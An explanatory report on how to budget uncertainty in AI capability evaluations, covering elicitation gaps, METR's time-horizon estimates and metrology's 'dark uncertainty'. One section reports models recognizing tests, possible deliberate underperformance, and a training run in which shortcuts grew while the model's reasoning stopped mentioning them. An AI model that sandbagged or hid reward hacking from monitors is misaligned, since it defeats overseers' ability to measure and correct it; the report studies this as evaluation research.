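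More computing time does not help with every task. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared security agents on attack and defence tasks. Larger budgets raised success on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, though more for some models than others. On an exercise in investigating attacks, extra spending and tool use brought no meaningful improvement.

Retries and extra training can also close part of the gap. McFadyen and colleagues found that scores rose by 6 to 17 points between a model's first answer and its best one. On Humanity's Last Exam, the rise was 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9 points without this feedback. These gains overlap with those in the table, so adding them would count some of the improvement twice.

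Extra training can take little compute. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) gave a simulated attacker eight hours on one H100, a data-centre chip. One round of self-training, in which a hacking agent trains on its own successful attempts, took 7.1 of those hours, including the final test. Allowing the agent more rounds of interaction with its target helped only up to 40 rounds, so an evaluator who tried only that method might have concluded that the agent had reached its limit.

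### The international network's recommended practice

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators. It treats elicitation as a series of experiments. Evaluators change the instructions, the format or settings such as reasoning effort, and record each change, the reason for it and its effect. They should also record the settings they rejected.

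The guidance asks evaluators to divide their tasks into three sets with no overlap. They use the first, perhaps two to five tasks, to see how the model behaves. They try out prompts and settings on a tuning set, typically 70% to 80% of the tasks. The remaining 20% to 30% form the evaluation set, which they use only for the reported score, after the settings are final. According to the network, tuning and reporting on the same tasks is among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

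Suppose evaluators try ten equally good prompts on the same 100 questions and report the highest score. If each score has a standard error of 4 points, the highest of the ten will on average be about 1.5 standard errors, or 6 points, above the true value. Retesting the selected prompt on new questions removes this bias.

But the split makes the final score less precise. If evaluators with 400 tasks hold back 20% to 30% for the final score, they report on only 80 to 120 tasks, and the standard error of an 80% score rises from 2.0 percentage points to between 3.7 and 4.5. The network notes that the percentages are only a starting point and that evaluators with many tasks can tune on a smaller share.

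Evaluators should also report how randomly the model picked its words, how much reasoning effort they allowed, which company ran the model and whether safeguards were on. The same model can perform worse with one provider than another, so the guidance recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers, argues that without such details, a claim about a model's capability applies only to the configuration tested.

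The guidance has little on token budgets because it leaves problems specific to testing agents to other documents. Evaluators who follow it can therefore choose good prompts and still miss most of the gap that AISI found in cyber tasks.

### Models that recognize tests or hold back

Better prompts and more computing time may not help if a model recognizes a test and behaves differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In the worst case, the model deliberately underperforms. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment, and OpenAI has published similar examples of models reasoning about hidden tests and about whether a monitor would catch them breaking an instruction. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a separate section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear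 risks. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google also tempted Argon to sabotage safety monitoring, and that Argon did not.

Such observations do not show how many points a model lost, if any, because a model can write that it is probably being tested and still perform at its full ability. The International Network recommends reporting any awareness of testing that a model expresses, and warns that a model may recognize a test without writing that it has. Measuring unexpressed awareness is still an open research problem.

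One of Google's results shows how written reasoning can mislead evaluators. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to figures from Google's report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was taking fewer shortcuts. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs rose in proportion to the actual number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were later 126, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46.

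In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This supports Google's explanation that the penalty taught the model to stop mentioning them. But the run concerned shortcuts in training, and nobody has shown that a model would hide deliberate underperformance in the same way.

There is also evidence that models have difficulty manipulating their written reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, found little such control in the leading models it tested. Cheng points to an exception, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had more control over its reasoning than any model current in October 2026. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for such control did not yet exist.

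An uncertainty budget is a poor way to represent deliberate underperformance. Suppose a model scores 40%, and its evaluators see a 5% chance that it is holding back 30 points. If *p* is the probability and *D* the size of the gap, the average gap is *pD* = 1.5 points and its standard deviation is *D*√(*p*(1 − *p*)) = 6.5 points. On these figures alone, the evaluators would report 41.5%, with an interval from about 28% to 55%. But the true value would be either 40% or 70%, and the interval excludes 70%, the value that matters for safety. It is clearer to report 40% as the score if the model did not hold back, and to state the probability and possible size of the gap separately. However, evaluators have little basis for choosing a probability such as the 5% assumed here. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists efficient ways to detect suppressed capabilities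 among the research that is still needed.

### Entering a measured gap in the budget

For an ordinary elicitation gap, evaluators add their best estimate of the gap to the score and include that estimate's uncertainty in the budget. Suppose a developer tests a new model on 400 questions like those in Humanity's Last Exam, with the usual limit of 64,000 tokens. The model answers 40% correctly, and the danger threshold is 60%. The standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6/400), or 2.4 points, so the score is about eight standard errors below the threshold.

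The six models that McFadyen and colleagues tested gained an average of 11.9 points from a larger budget, so the corrected score is 51.9%. This correction is uncertain for two reasons. If the 10.4 in the table is the standard deviation between models, a new model may differ from the average by about that much. The average is also uncertain by 10.4/√6 = 4.2 points, because it comes from only six models. Together these give √(10.4² + 4.2²) = 11.2 points, and including the sampling error of 2.4 points brings the total to √(2.4² + 11.2²) = 11.5 points.

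A normal distribution with this spread would put much of the interval below 40%, but extra computing time can't lower the score, because in McFadyen's scoring a success counts from the moment the model reaches it. An exponential distribution suits the gap better because it starts at zero and larger values are steadily less likely. Its standard deviation also equals its average, and the two are close here (11.2 and 11.9).

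| Treatment of the gap | Best estimate | 95% interval | Chance that the true value is above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 40% | 35% to 45% | practically zero |
| Wider interval, no correction | 40% | 17% to 63% | 4% |
| Correction, normal distribution | 52% | 29% to 75% | 24% |
| Correction, exponential distribution | 52% | 38% to 84% | 19% |
| Gap measured on the model itself | 52% | 44% to 60% | 2% to 3% |

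If an evaluator widens the interval without moving its centre, the estimated chance of exceeding the threshold is only 4%, about a fifth of the figure with a proper correction. The exact shape of the distribution matters less, and the choice of experiment matters more. When only the attempts without feedback to the models are counted, the average gain is 8.3 points and the chance falls to about 9%. With feedback, the gain is 15.5 points and the chance is about 28%. An evaluator should choose between these figures according to whether the people who might misuse the model could tell a right answer from a wrong one.

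The last row shows what the developer could gain by measuring the gap directly. Suppose it repeats 100 of the questions with the larger budget, and the model solves 12 that it failed before and still solves all those it got right. The gap is then 12 points with a standard error of √(0.12 × 0.88/100), or 3.2 points, instead of 11.2. The total falls to about 4 points. Such a check need not be expensive. AISI's cyber runs cost about $10 each on average with a limit of 50 million tokens, so five runs on each of 100 similar tasks would cost about $5,000.

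The correction covers only the gap between the two token budgets. It leaves out any gains from still more tokens, a better scaffold or extra training. The six models in the study are also older than the one under test. For these reasons, 11.9 points is more likely to be too small than too large.

### How much elicitation is enough

Critics can object that strong elicitation produces scores nobody would see in ordinary use. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions per attempt and counted a success if any answer was right. When they counted only the first or last answer in attempts without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The fall was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, so a patient asking for advice would get the worse answer.

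Whether the higher score is an overstatement depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. Evaluators making a claim about ordinary users should use ordinary settings and should not add the full correction. If the claim is about what a determined attacker could do, they should match the attacker's effort. An attacker who breaks into a computer system knows that the attempt worked, so in that case it is reasonable to count a success on any attempt.

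Developers seldom show that their tests meet this standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave half marks to one framework's promise to avoid underestimating capabilities through better prompts, extra training and tools, because the developer had neither compared these methods with what attackers might do nor shown by experiment that they were enough. The standard also rises as tokens get cheaper, because attackers can then afford budgets that were unrealistic when the developer ran its tests.

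Even a developer that tries hard to bring out a model's capability cannot know how much it has missed until someone gets a better result. According to AISI, larger budgets for cyber evaluations rarely changed the results before November 2025. An evaluator at that time could have had good evidence from existing models that the gap between measured and actual capability was nearly zero, entered that figure in the uncertainty budget, and been badly wrong about the next models.

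Evaluators can at least check whether a score is still rising when they stop. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score *y* at the full budget *B* with the score at half of it:

growth per tenfold increase = (*y*(*B*) − *y*(*B*/2))/log₁₀ 2.

If the last doubling of the budget adds 2 points, the score is rising by 2/log₁₀(2), or about 6.6 points per tenfold increase. McFadyen and colleagues call a rate below 1 point weak. All ten models they examined on AISI's short cyber tasks were still improving faster than that at 50 million tokens, so even these experiments give only a lower limit for the gap. A flat curve is better evidence, but it applies only to the scaffold and tools in that test, and another team may still find a method that raises the score.

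## A worked budget for METR's time-horizon estimates

In March 2026 METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The same month METR published a list of the main sources of uncertainty in its time horizons, with a rough size for most of them. The list contains enough numbers to build an uncertainty budget, though METR does not present it as one.

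### From passed tasks to hours

METR's suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest takes a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. To find these times, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of how long the successful attempts took, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the task lengths are such estimates.

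The AI model attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its success rates:

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−β(ln *h* − ln *t*))).

Here *t* is the time a human takes to complete the task, *p* is the predicted chance of success, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. Fitting the model means finding the *h* and β that make the observed results most likely. Each task's weight is 1 divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of nine tasks counts as much as three unrelated ones.

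The odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), equal (*h*/*t*)^β. At an 80% success rate the odds are 4, so the 80% time horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon, which implies a β of about 0.6. The odds therefore fall by only about a third each time the task length doubles.

Because the curve is so shallow, small errors change the horizon a lot. In the GUM's terms, the sensitivity coefficient of ln *h* with respect to the log-odds is 1/β, or about 1.7. Suppose a grading fault lowers the log-odds equally on all tasks, by enough to cut a 50% success rate to 45%. The log-odds fall by 0.2 and ln *h* by about 0.34, which shortens the time horizon by 29%.

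### What the published interval covers

For each bootstrap sample, METR randomly draws task families, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and fits the curve again.

Drawing whole families and tasks matters because repeated attempts at the same task tend to end the same way. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if attempts were independent and success depended only on task length, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would be all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%. A bootstrap that drew single attempts from one pool would therefore produce too narrow an interval.

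The published interval covers chance variation between attempts and the choice of tasks, which METR considers the largest source of uncertainty. It does not cover errors in the human times or the effects of the curve type, scaffold and token limits, because these are the same in every bootstrap sample.

METR's staff do not treat the estimates as precise. METR estimated the time horizon of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A METR note on the method's limitations includes a comment from one of its main authors that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

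### Converting the list into entries

Errors in a time horizon are multiplicative. If all the human times are 20% too long, the horizon is also 20% too long, whether it is ten minutes or ten hours. Taking natural logarithms turns products into sums, so the usual rules for combining uncertainties apply. On the log scale, a standard uncertainty of 0.10 is about 10%, and one of 0.69 is a factor of 2.

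**Choice of tasks.** The published interval is lopsided even on a logarithmic scale, with its lower limit a factor of 2.3 below the estimate and its upper limit a factor of 5.5 above it. Dividing the natural logarithm of each factor by 1.96 gives a standard uncertainty of ln(12/5.3)/1.96 = 0.42 downward and ln(66/12)/1.96 = 0.87 upward.

**Choice of curve.** METR tried eleven other ways of fitting Opus 4.6's results because the standard curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few careless failures there count heavily and make the whole curve shallower. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved its record.

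Reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. There is no reason to favour any value between no change and a 35% reduction, so the correction is the midpoint of that range on the logarithmic scale, a factor of √0.65 = 0.81. The standard uncertainty is the full width of the range in natural log units divided by √12, or 0.43/√12 = 0.12.

This correction may be too small. METR also tested how well each method predicted results on task families left out of the fit, and the standard curve with one slope shared by all AI models predicted best. This method estimates a time horizon of about 8.4 hours for Opus 4.6, 30% below the published estimate. Nguyen and Fithian also found that a shared slope predicted better on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy, and that a curve that can bend did better still.

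Their curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are only slightly harder for AI, so a small gain in ability there increases the horizon substantially. For some older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. METR's finding that reasonable curves generally stay inside the interval seems more reliable for Opus 4.6 than for those models.

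**Noise in task lengths.** METR compared different people's times on the same tasks, and compared researchers' estimates with measured times. On a logarithmic scale, the standard deviation is 0.78 for one person's time and 1.05 for an estimate, so about 80% of single timings are within a factor of 3 of the true length, and about 80% of estimates are within a factor of 4.

Such errors don't cancel at the top of the range, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose times were overestimated. A strong model that passes them therefore gets too much credit. METR estimated the size of this effect with SIMEX, which involves adding noise to the data, measuring how the result changes and extrapolating back to no noise. With the standard curve, adding as much noise as the data already contain raises Opus 4.6's horizon by roughly 56% on the fitted trend, so removing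 the existing noise should lower it by 36%. Individual simulations ranged from no change to a 150% rise. In a cruder check, METR capped task lengths at 8 hours, which lowered recent models' horizons by only 10% to 15%.

METR puts the reduction at about 30%, with anything from 0% to 60% possible, which gives a correction factor of 0.70. If the range is roughly a 95% interval, dividing its log width, ln(1/0.40) = 0.92, by 3.92 gives a standard uncertainty of 0.23. This entry covers uncertainty about the size of the bias. Scatter in the human times matters less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, found that including uncertainty in human times widens the intervals by only 14%.

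**Baseline conventions.** METR had to decide whose times to use and how to average them. Using times from top engineers at AI companies, who would be faster than its contractors, would shorten the horizons. An ordinary average would lengthen the human times by about 25%. METR also ignores failed human attempts, on the grounds that people often failed for irrelevant reasons, but a failed attempt that lasted five hours is some evidence that the task takes longer than that. METR puts the effect of such conventions at more than a factor of 1.25.

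This entry has no correction because the direction is unclear. "More than" means that 1.25 is not an outer limit, so it is better to enter ln 1.25 = 0.22 as one standard uncertainty. This fits ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, where counting failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, or 1.1 to 1.7 standard uncertainties. The entry is unnecessary if the measurand is defined by METR's own conventions.

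| Source of uncertainty | METR's figure for Opus 4.6 or recent models | Correction | Standard uncertainty (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks and luck in attempts | 5.3 to 66 hours | None | 0.42 down, 0.87 up |
| Choice of curve | 0% to 35% lower | × 0.81 | 0.12 |
| Noise in task lengths | About 30% lower, range 0% to 60% | × 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Baseline conventions | More than a factor of 1.25 | None | 0.22 |
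| Incomplete elicitation | – | Upward, no figure | No figure |

The last line of the uncertainty budget is not on METR's March list. METR checks whether a model had enough tokens, but cyber results from Britain's AI Security Institute suggest that a larger token budget can make a time horizon several times longer. The uncertainty budget corrects for the errors that probably raised the estimate, but not for the one that probably lowered it.

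### The total

Applying both corrections gives 12 × 0.81 × 0.70 = 6.8 hours. The three entries that the bootstrap leaves out combine to √(0.12² + 0.23² + 0.22²) = 0.34, which, with a coverage factor of 1.96, gives an interval extending a factor of about 1.95 either way. Adding the uncertainty from the choice of tasks gives √(0.42² + 0.34²) = 0.54 downward and √(0.87² + 0.34²) = 0.93 upward.

| Budget | Best estimate (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
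|---|---|---|
| Published: choice of tasks and luck in attempts | 12 | 5.3 to 66 |
| Omitted effects alone | 6.8 | 3.5 to 13 |
| Both together | 6.8 | 2.4 to 42 |

Combining the lower and upper uncertainties separately is a shortcut, but using a skewed distribution that matches the published limits gives almost the same interval. Including the omitted effects lowers the estimate by 43% but widens the interval by only about 15% on the logarithmic scale. The choice of tasks still accounts for 60% of the variance on the lower side and 87% on the upper side, which agrees with METR's view that it matters most.

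The corrected estimate of 6.8 hours lies inside the published interval only because that interval is so wide. If METR had four times as many tasks of the same kinds, with the same mix of lengths and the same noise, the interval around 12 hours would shrink to about 8 to 28 hours and exclude the corrected estimate.

The arithmetic treats the entries as independent, but the curve and noise entries are not. METR applied the noise correction to four different curves and got results between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes, so multiplying the two corrections gives a value at the bottom of that range. The shared-slope curve had already lowered the estimate most, and removing the noise lowers it only another 6%. The two corrections therefore partly fix the same error. Using the average of METR's four results, about 7.3 hours, would move the interval to 2.5 to 46 hours. If the curve and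 noise uncertainties were fully correlated, the original total would run from 2.1 to 45 hours instead of 2.4 to 42.

The entry for baseline conventions has more influence than this overlap. ErnestScribbler also calculated that horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 if all the human times were wrong in the same direction by one standard deviation of the spread between people. Entering that as the standard uncertainty would widen the interval to roughly 1 to 76 hours. This is a stress test, and METR's pool of contractors would have to be very unusual to be that far off as a group. But the pool might not be equally skilled at every task length. If stronger people attempted the harder tasks, the error would vary with task length and could also distort the growth trend. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

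### Removing the public tasks

About 15% of the suite's tasks are public, so an AI company could have trained on them, accidentally or deliberately. When METR left those tasks out, most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5% to 10%. Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Nearly all of the fall came from RE-Bench, a group of five public AI research tasks. Opus 4.6 did far better on them than Opus 4.5 and passed every attempt at one that Opus 4.5 always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any public task in the suite, and METR ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorized any. The RE-Bench tasks are optimization problems, which Opus 4.6 is unusually good at. The most likely explanation is that a handful of long tasks happened to suit this model.

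The bootstrap already measures this kind of variation, so the fall is not a separate error. Its size is also unsurprising: 0.51 on the logarithmic scale, or about 1.2 times the downward standard uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Entering the fall as a third correction would count task selection twice and lower the best estimate to about 4 hours. When METR combined private tasks with the noise correction, the four curves gave estimates between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes.

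If Anthropic's assurance were wrong, however, the 40% would be a real bias and would belong in the budget as a correction.

### The regularization mistake

Until March 3, 2026, METR's software was not finding the most likely curve. It maximized

*C* × (weighted log-likelihood) − β², with *C* = 10.

The second term penalizes steep slopes, and METR found no good reason to pull these slopes toward zero. The penalty made every curve a little too shallow. A strong model passes most of the suite, so its results mostly constrain the curve at task lengths below its horizon, and a shallower curve through those results reaches 50% at a longer task length. The penalty therefore lengthened the horizon estimates for strong models. It shortened them for weak models, whose results lie mostly beyond their horizons.

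The newsletter Natural20 reported the earlier figure for Opus 4.6 as 14.5 hours, with an interval reaching 98 hours. The correction thus lowered the estimate by about 17% and the upper limit by a third. Other recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%. The mistake had lengthened the horizons of strong, recent models and shortened those of weak ones, so it had also made progress look somewhat faster than it was.

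A budget drawn up in February would have omitted this unrecognized error. A 20% reduction is a factor of 1.25, so the error was as large as the whole entry for baseline conventions and larger than the standard uncertainty for the choice of curve. The published interval was wide enough to contain the corrected value, but its width came from a shortage of tasks, not the penalty.

METR found the mistake in its own code, which is public along with the data. It removed the effect by raising *C* to 100,000, a value large enough that the penalty no longer matters. After finding the mistake, METR also searched for other weaknesses and compiled the March list.

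### Running out of long tasks

The suite contains no task longer than 30 hours. In a February progress report, METR (2026) described it as "now nearly saturated", meaning that the best models pass almost every task. Cotra, who works at METR, attributed the wide interval for Opus 4.6 to this saturation and did not take the 12-hour figure literally. With too few failures on long tasks, the data set only a weak upper limit on the task length at which the success curve falls to 50%.

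The upper limits of the published interval (66 hours) and the corrected one (42 hours) are both longer than the longest task, so they depend on the assumption that success keeps falling along the same curve at lengths nobody tested. On May 8, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". The upper part of the Opus 4.6 interval is best read as "more than 16 hours".

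Adding many more long tasks could reduce the uncertainty from task selection but increase the bias from noisy task lengths. Long tasks are expensive to write and to time, and most of the existing ones lack measured human times, so their lengths have to be estimated. One researcher's estimate has a standard deviation of 1.05 on the logarithmic scale, compared with 0.39 for the average of four people's times (0.78/√4).

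METR has since changed what it tests. In September 2026, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five demanding tasks over ten business days to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. One task was a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly, and another tested conceptual argument. We would learn little from resampling five tasks about how the model would do on a sixth, so a verdict based on them has to depend more on judgment.

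On November 20, METR released an assessment by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the old suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers considered useful.

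Tasks like that one are graded by a person's judgment instead of an automatic pass-or-fail check. A budget for the new suite would therefore need an entry for disagreement between graders, which the March budget does not need. The Opus 4.6 figures can't be used to estimate the size of that entry.

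## Checking a budget against independent repeat measurements

An uncertainty budget has no entry for an error its author hasn't thought of. A second team that measures the same thing may avoid that error, or make a different one, and the two results will then differ by more than their stated uncertainties allow. Metrologists call the unexplained part of this scatter dark uncertainty.

### Lead in tuna

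In a European comparison called IMEP-20, laboratories measured the lead in tuna and stated their uncertainties. If those uncertainties had been right, the results would have had a standard deviation of 0.031 parts per million (ppm). The observed figure was 0.122, even with outliers discounted, according to Thompson and Ellison's 2012 brief, *Dark uncertainty*. Because the variances of independent errors add, the dark uncertainty is

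√(0.122² − 0.031²) = 0.118 ppm.

The errors the laboratories allowed for therefore explain only about 6% of the variance. A typical participant should have stated an uncertainty four times as large as the one it reported.

In an earlier 2011 paper, also called *Dark uncertainty*, Thompson and Ellison made the same comparison for a range of chemical methods, using routine tests and international comparisons. They compared uncertainties calculated by the GUM procedure with the reproducibility standard deviation, which is the scatter in results when different laboratories repeat the whole measurement. The calculated uncertainties were generally much too small. Bailey later found the same for comparisons between laboratories in general.

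### Budgets from parts or from scatter

Chemists disagree about how to respond, and the 2012 brief calls the two camps "splitters" and "lumpers." Splitters want a more detailed budget that models every step. Lumpers would stop early and use the reproducibility standard deviation as the uncertainty. They argue that a chemical procedure involves too many interactions to model, and that each laboratory runs it under slightly different conditions, so even unknown effects add to the scatter between their results. Splitters answer that laboratories using the same method share its bias, so the scatter doesn't include that bias.

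*Dark uncertainty* accepts both criticisms. It also cites a 2008 study by Ellison and Mathieson in which the scatter between laboratories was typically 1.5 to 2 times the uncertainty built up from parts. If the budget total is *u* and the ratio is *f*, the dark uncertainty is *u*√(*f*² − 1), or between 1.1*u* and 1.7*u*, so the missing errors are at least as large as all the listed ones together. The evidence therefore favours the lumpers on the size of the uncertainty, although even their figure is too small if the method is biased. However, only the splitters' budget shows a laboratory which step to improve.

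The two approaches work best as a check on each other. In food analysis, the scatter between laboratories is usually about twice the scatter within one. In the pesticide example, a single laboratory's repeated tests varied by 10%, so a chemist could expect about 20% between laboratories. The first budget came to only 10.1%, and that gap would have been a reason to look for a missing effect before anyone thought of extraction losses. But if every laboratory lost the same 30% of the pesticide, comparing their results would not reveal the loss.

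Laboratories also tend to measure their precision on control materials, which are often finely ground and well mixed and so give more consistent results than the food that customers send in. In the 2008 study, laboratories that based their uncertainty on repeatability alone were by far the most likely to have errors much larger than they had stated.

### Four ways to combine results that disagree

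Suppose *N* laboratories report values *x*ᵢ with standard uncertainties *u*ᵢ. The usual average *x̄* weights each value by 1/*u*ᵢ². The Birge ratio, named after the physicist who compiled the 1929 constants, measures whether the values scatter too much around it:

*R* = √(*Q*/(*N* − 1)), where *Q* = Σ (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)²/*u*ᵢ².

If the stated uncertainties are right and the errors are independent, *Q* averages *N* − 1 and *R* is close to 1. An *R* of 3 means that the values scatter three times as widely as the stated uncertainties imply.

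The Particle Data Group, which publishes the standard tables of particle properties, uses the same formula for its scale factor. When the ratio is moderately above 1, the group multiplies the uncertainty of the average by the ratio and leaves the average unchanged. *Review of Particle Physics* (Navas et al., 2024) explains that at least one experiment has probably understated its error, but because nobody knows which, the group assumes that all of them did so by the same factor. If two equally precise results lie far apart, the scaled uncertainty is half the distance between them. When the ratio is very large, the group may make an educated guess at the uncertainty or give no average.

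A random-effects model instead gives each laboratory an extra error of its own:

*x*ᵢ = μ + λᵢ + εᵢ.

Here μ is the true value, εᵢ is the error that the laboratory allowed for, with standard deviation *u*ᵢ, and λᵢ is the error it missed. The missed errors have mean zero and standard deviation τ, which is the dark uncertainty. A simple way to estimate τ is to add τ² to every *u*ᵢ² and increase τ until *Q* falls to *N* − 1. Each result then has weight 1/(*u*ᵢ² + τ²), so a laboratory that claims a tiny uncertainty no longer dominates the average.

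A single τ implies that all the laboratories are equally likely to miss errors of a given size. In *Errors-in-variables calibration with dark uncertainty* (2022), Cecelski, Toman and colleagues also tried a version that gives each laboratory its own dark uncertainty.

CODATA, the committee that recommends values for the physical constants, multiplies all the uncertainties by the same expansion factor, chosen so that no result lies more than two expanded uncertainties from the recommended value. The factor therefore depends on the result furthest from the recommended value relative to its uncertainty, whereas the Birge ratio depends on all the results.

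*Titanic overconfidence* (Dixson, Pintar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from chip manufacturing. Three methods measured the width of the same tiny lines. Two kinds of electron microscope gave 12.9 ± 0.3 and 13.4 ± 0.2 nanometres, and X-ray scattering gave 12.6 ± 0.3, all with 95% coverage. The Birge ratio is 3.3. The table applies each approach to these results. The random-effects figures are from that paper, and the others follow from the formulas above.

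| Approach | Assumption about the excess scatter | Width, with 95% coverage (nm) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weighted average | There is none | 13.1 ± 0.15 |
| CODATA's expansion factor (1.6) | All uncertainties are too small by a factor that the worst result sets | 13.1 ± 0.24 |
| Birge ratio or scale factor (3.3) | All uncertainties are too small by the same factor | 13.1 ± 0.5 |
| Random effects | Each method has an unlisted error of its own | 13.0 ± 0.8 |

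The ordinary average has the narrowest interval even though all three results lie outside it. The random-effects interval is the widest, partly because three results are too few to estimate τ precisely. Dixson and colleagues put τ at 0.5 nm, but it could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.3 nm. The *NIST Consensus Builder User's Manual* (Koepke, Lafarge and colleagues, 2020) recommends a Bayesian version of the model when there are fewer than ten laboratories, but warns that the analyst's prior assumptions then strongly influence the result. The manual calls it "statistical malpractice" for analysts to try several methods and keep the answer they like best.

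For a reader who has only one laboratory's result, the relevant uncertainty is √(*u*² + τ²). Adding laboratories reduces the uncertainty of the average, but not of any single result. Readers of most AI evaluations have only one result, because usually one team runs one test.

### The gravitational constant

Newton's gravitational constant, *G*, is the best-known case of persistent disagreement. CODATA's current value, 6.67430 × 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻², is an average of 16 measurements. Kumar (2026), in *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic*, calculates a Birge ratio of 3.6 for them. The worst result, published by the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) in 2014, was 7.7 standard uncertainties from the average. CODATA had to multiply the uncertainties by 3.9 to bring it within two standard uncertainties, according to *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical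 Constants* (2024). Even so, the recommended value has a relative uncertainty of only 0.0022%, as *Space-Based Lock-In Determination of Newton's Gravitational Constant* (2026) notes, which is 0.00015 × 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻² in absolute terms.

Using the worst result to set the factor can have odd effects. In the same adjustment, six of 29 measured frequencies in hydrogen and deuterium were off by more than two standard uncertainties. CODATA therefore multiplied the uncertainties of about 60 pieces of data by 1.7, although four of the six had almost no influence on the result.

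In April 2026 physicists at the US standards institute, NIST, published the first replication of a high-precision measurement of *G*. They used BIPM's instrument, a torsion balance, in which heavy masses attract smaller ones and twist a thin metal strip. Scientific American's *One scientist's 10-year quest to calculate the strength of gravity* reports that the team replaced the disk that holds the small masses, rewrote the control software and repeated the experiment with sapphire masses as well as copper ones. The result was 6.67387. NIST puts this 0.0235% below BIPM's result, a gap about ten times as large as the uncertainty of CODATA's value. (The online abstract of *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST* (Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower figure, 6.67366 ± 0.00020.) Nobody has identified the cause of the gap, but since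 the balance was largely the same, it probably lies in something that changed with the move, such as the replaced parts, the laboratory or the analysis.

Kumar used the new measurement to test whether the scatter of the old ones is a good guide to the next. He left out BIPM's 2014 result because it came from the same balance. The NIST experiment produced four related values. Their total squared distance from the earlier average was 42.6, when it should have been about 4. Multiplying all the uncertainties by 3.0, the factor that fits the older measurements, reduces the total to 4.8, which is close to the expected value. But this assumes that NIST understated its own uncertainties as badly as earlier teams did. If Kumar widens only the uncertainty of the old average, the total is still 36.4. The four NIST values disagree with one another by 2.9 times as much as they should, which gives some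 support for widening both.

### Errors that every laboratory shares

None of these methods can detect a bias common to all the results. If every laboratory's value is too high by *B*, the average is also too high by *B*, and the differences *x*ᵢ − *x̄* do not change. *Q*, the Birge ratio, τ and the expansion factor therefore do not change either. Birge's six values of the Planck constant agreed well for this reason.

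Measurements of *G* once had a partly shared error of this kind. Many physicists timed the swings of a torsion balance and assumed that the stiffness of its fibre did not depend on how fast it twisted. In 1995 Kuroda showed that energy losses in the fibre make the measured value of *G* too high, according to *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (2012). The size of the error depends on the fibre, so part of it would have appeared as scatter between laboratories, while the rest raised every such result.

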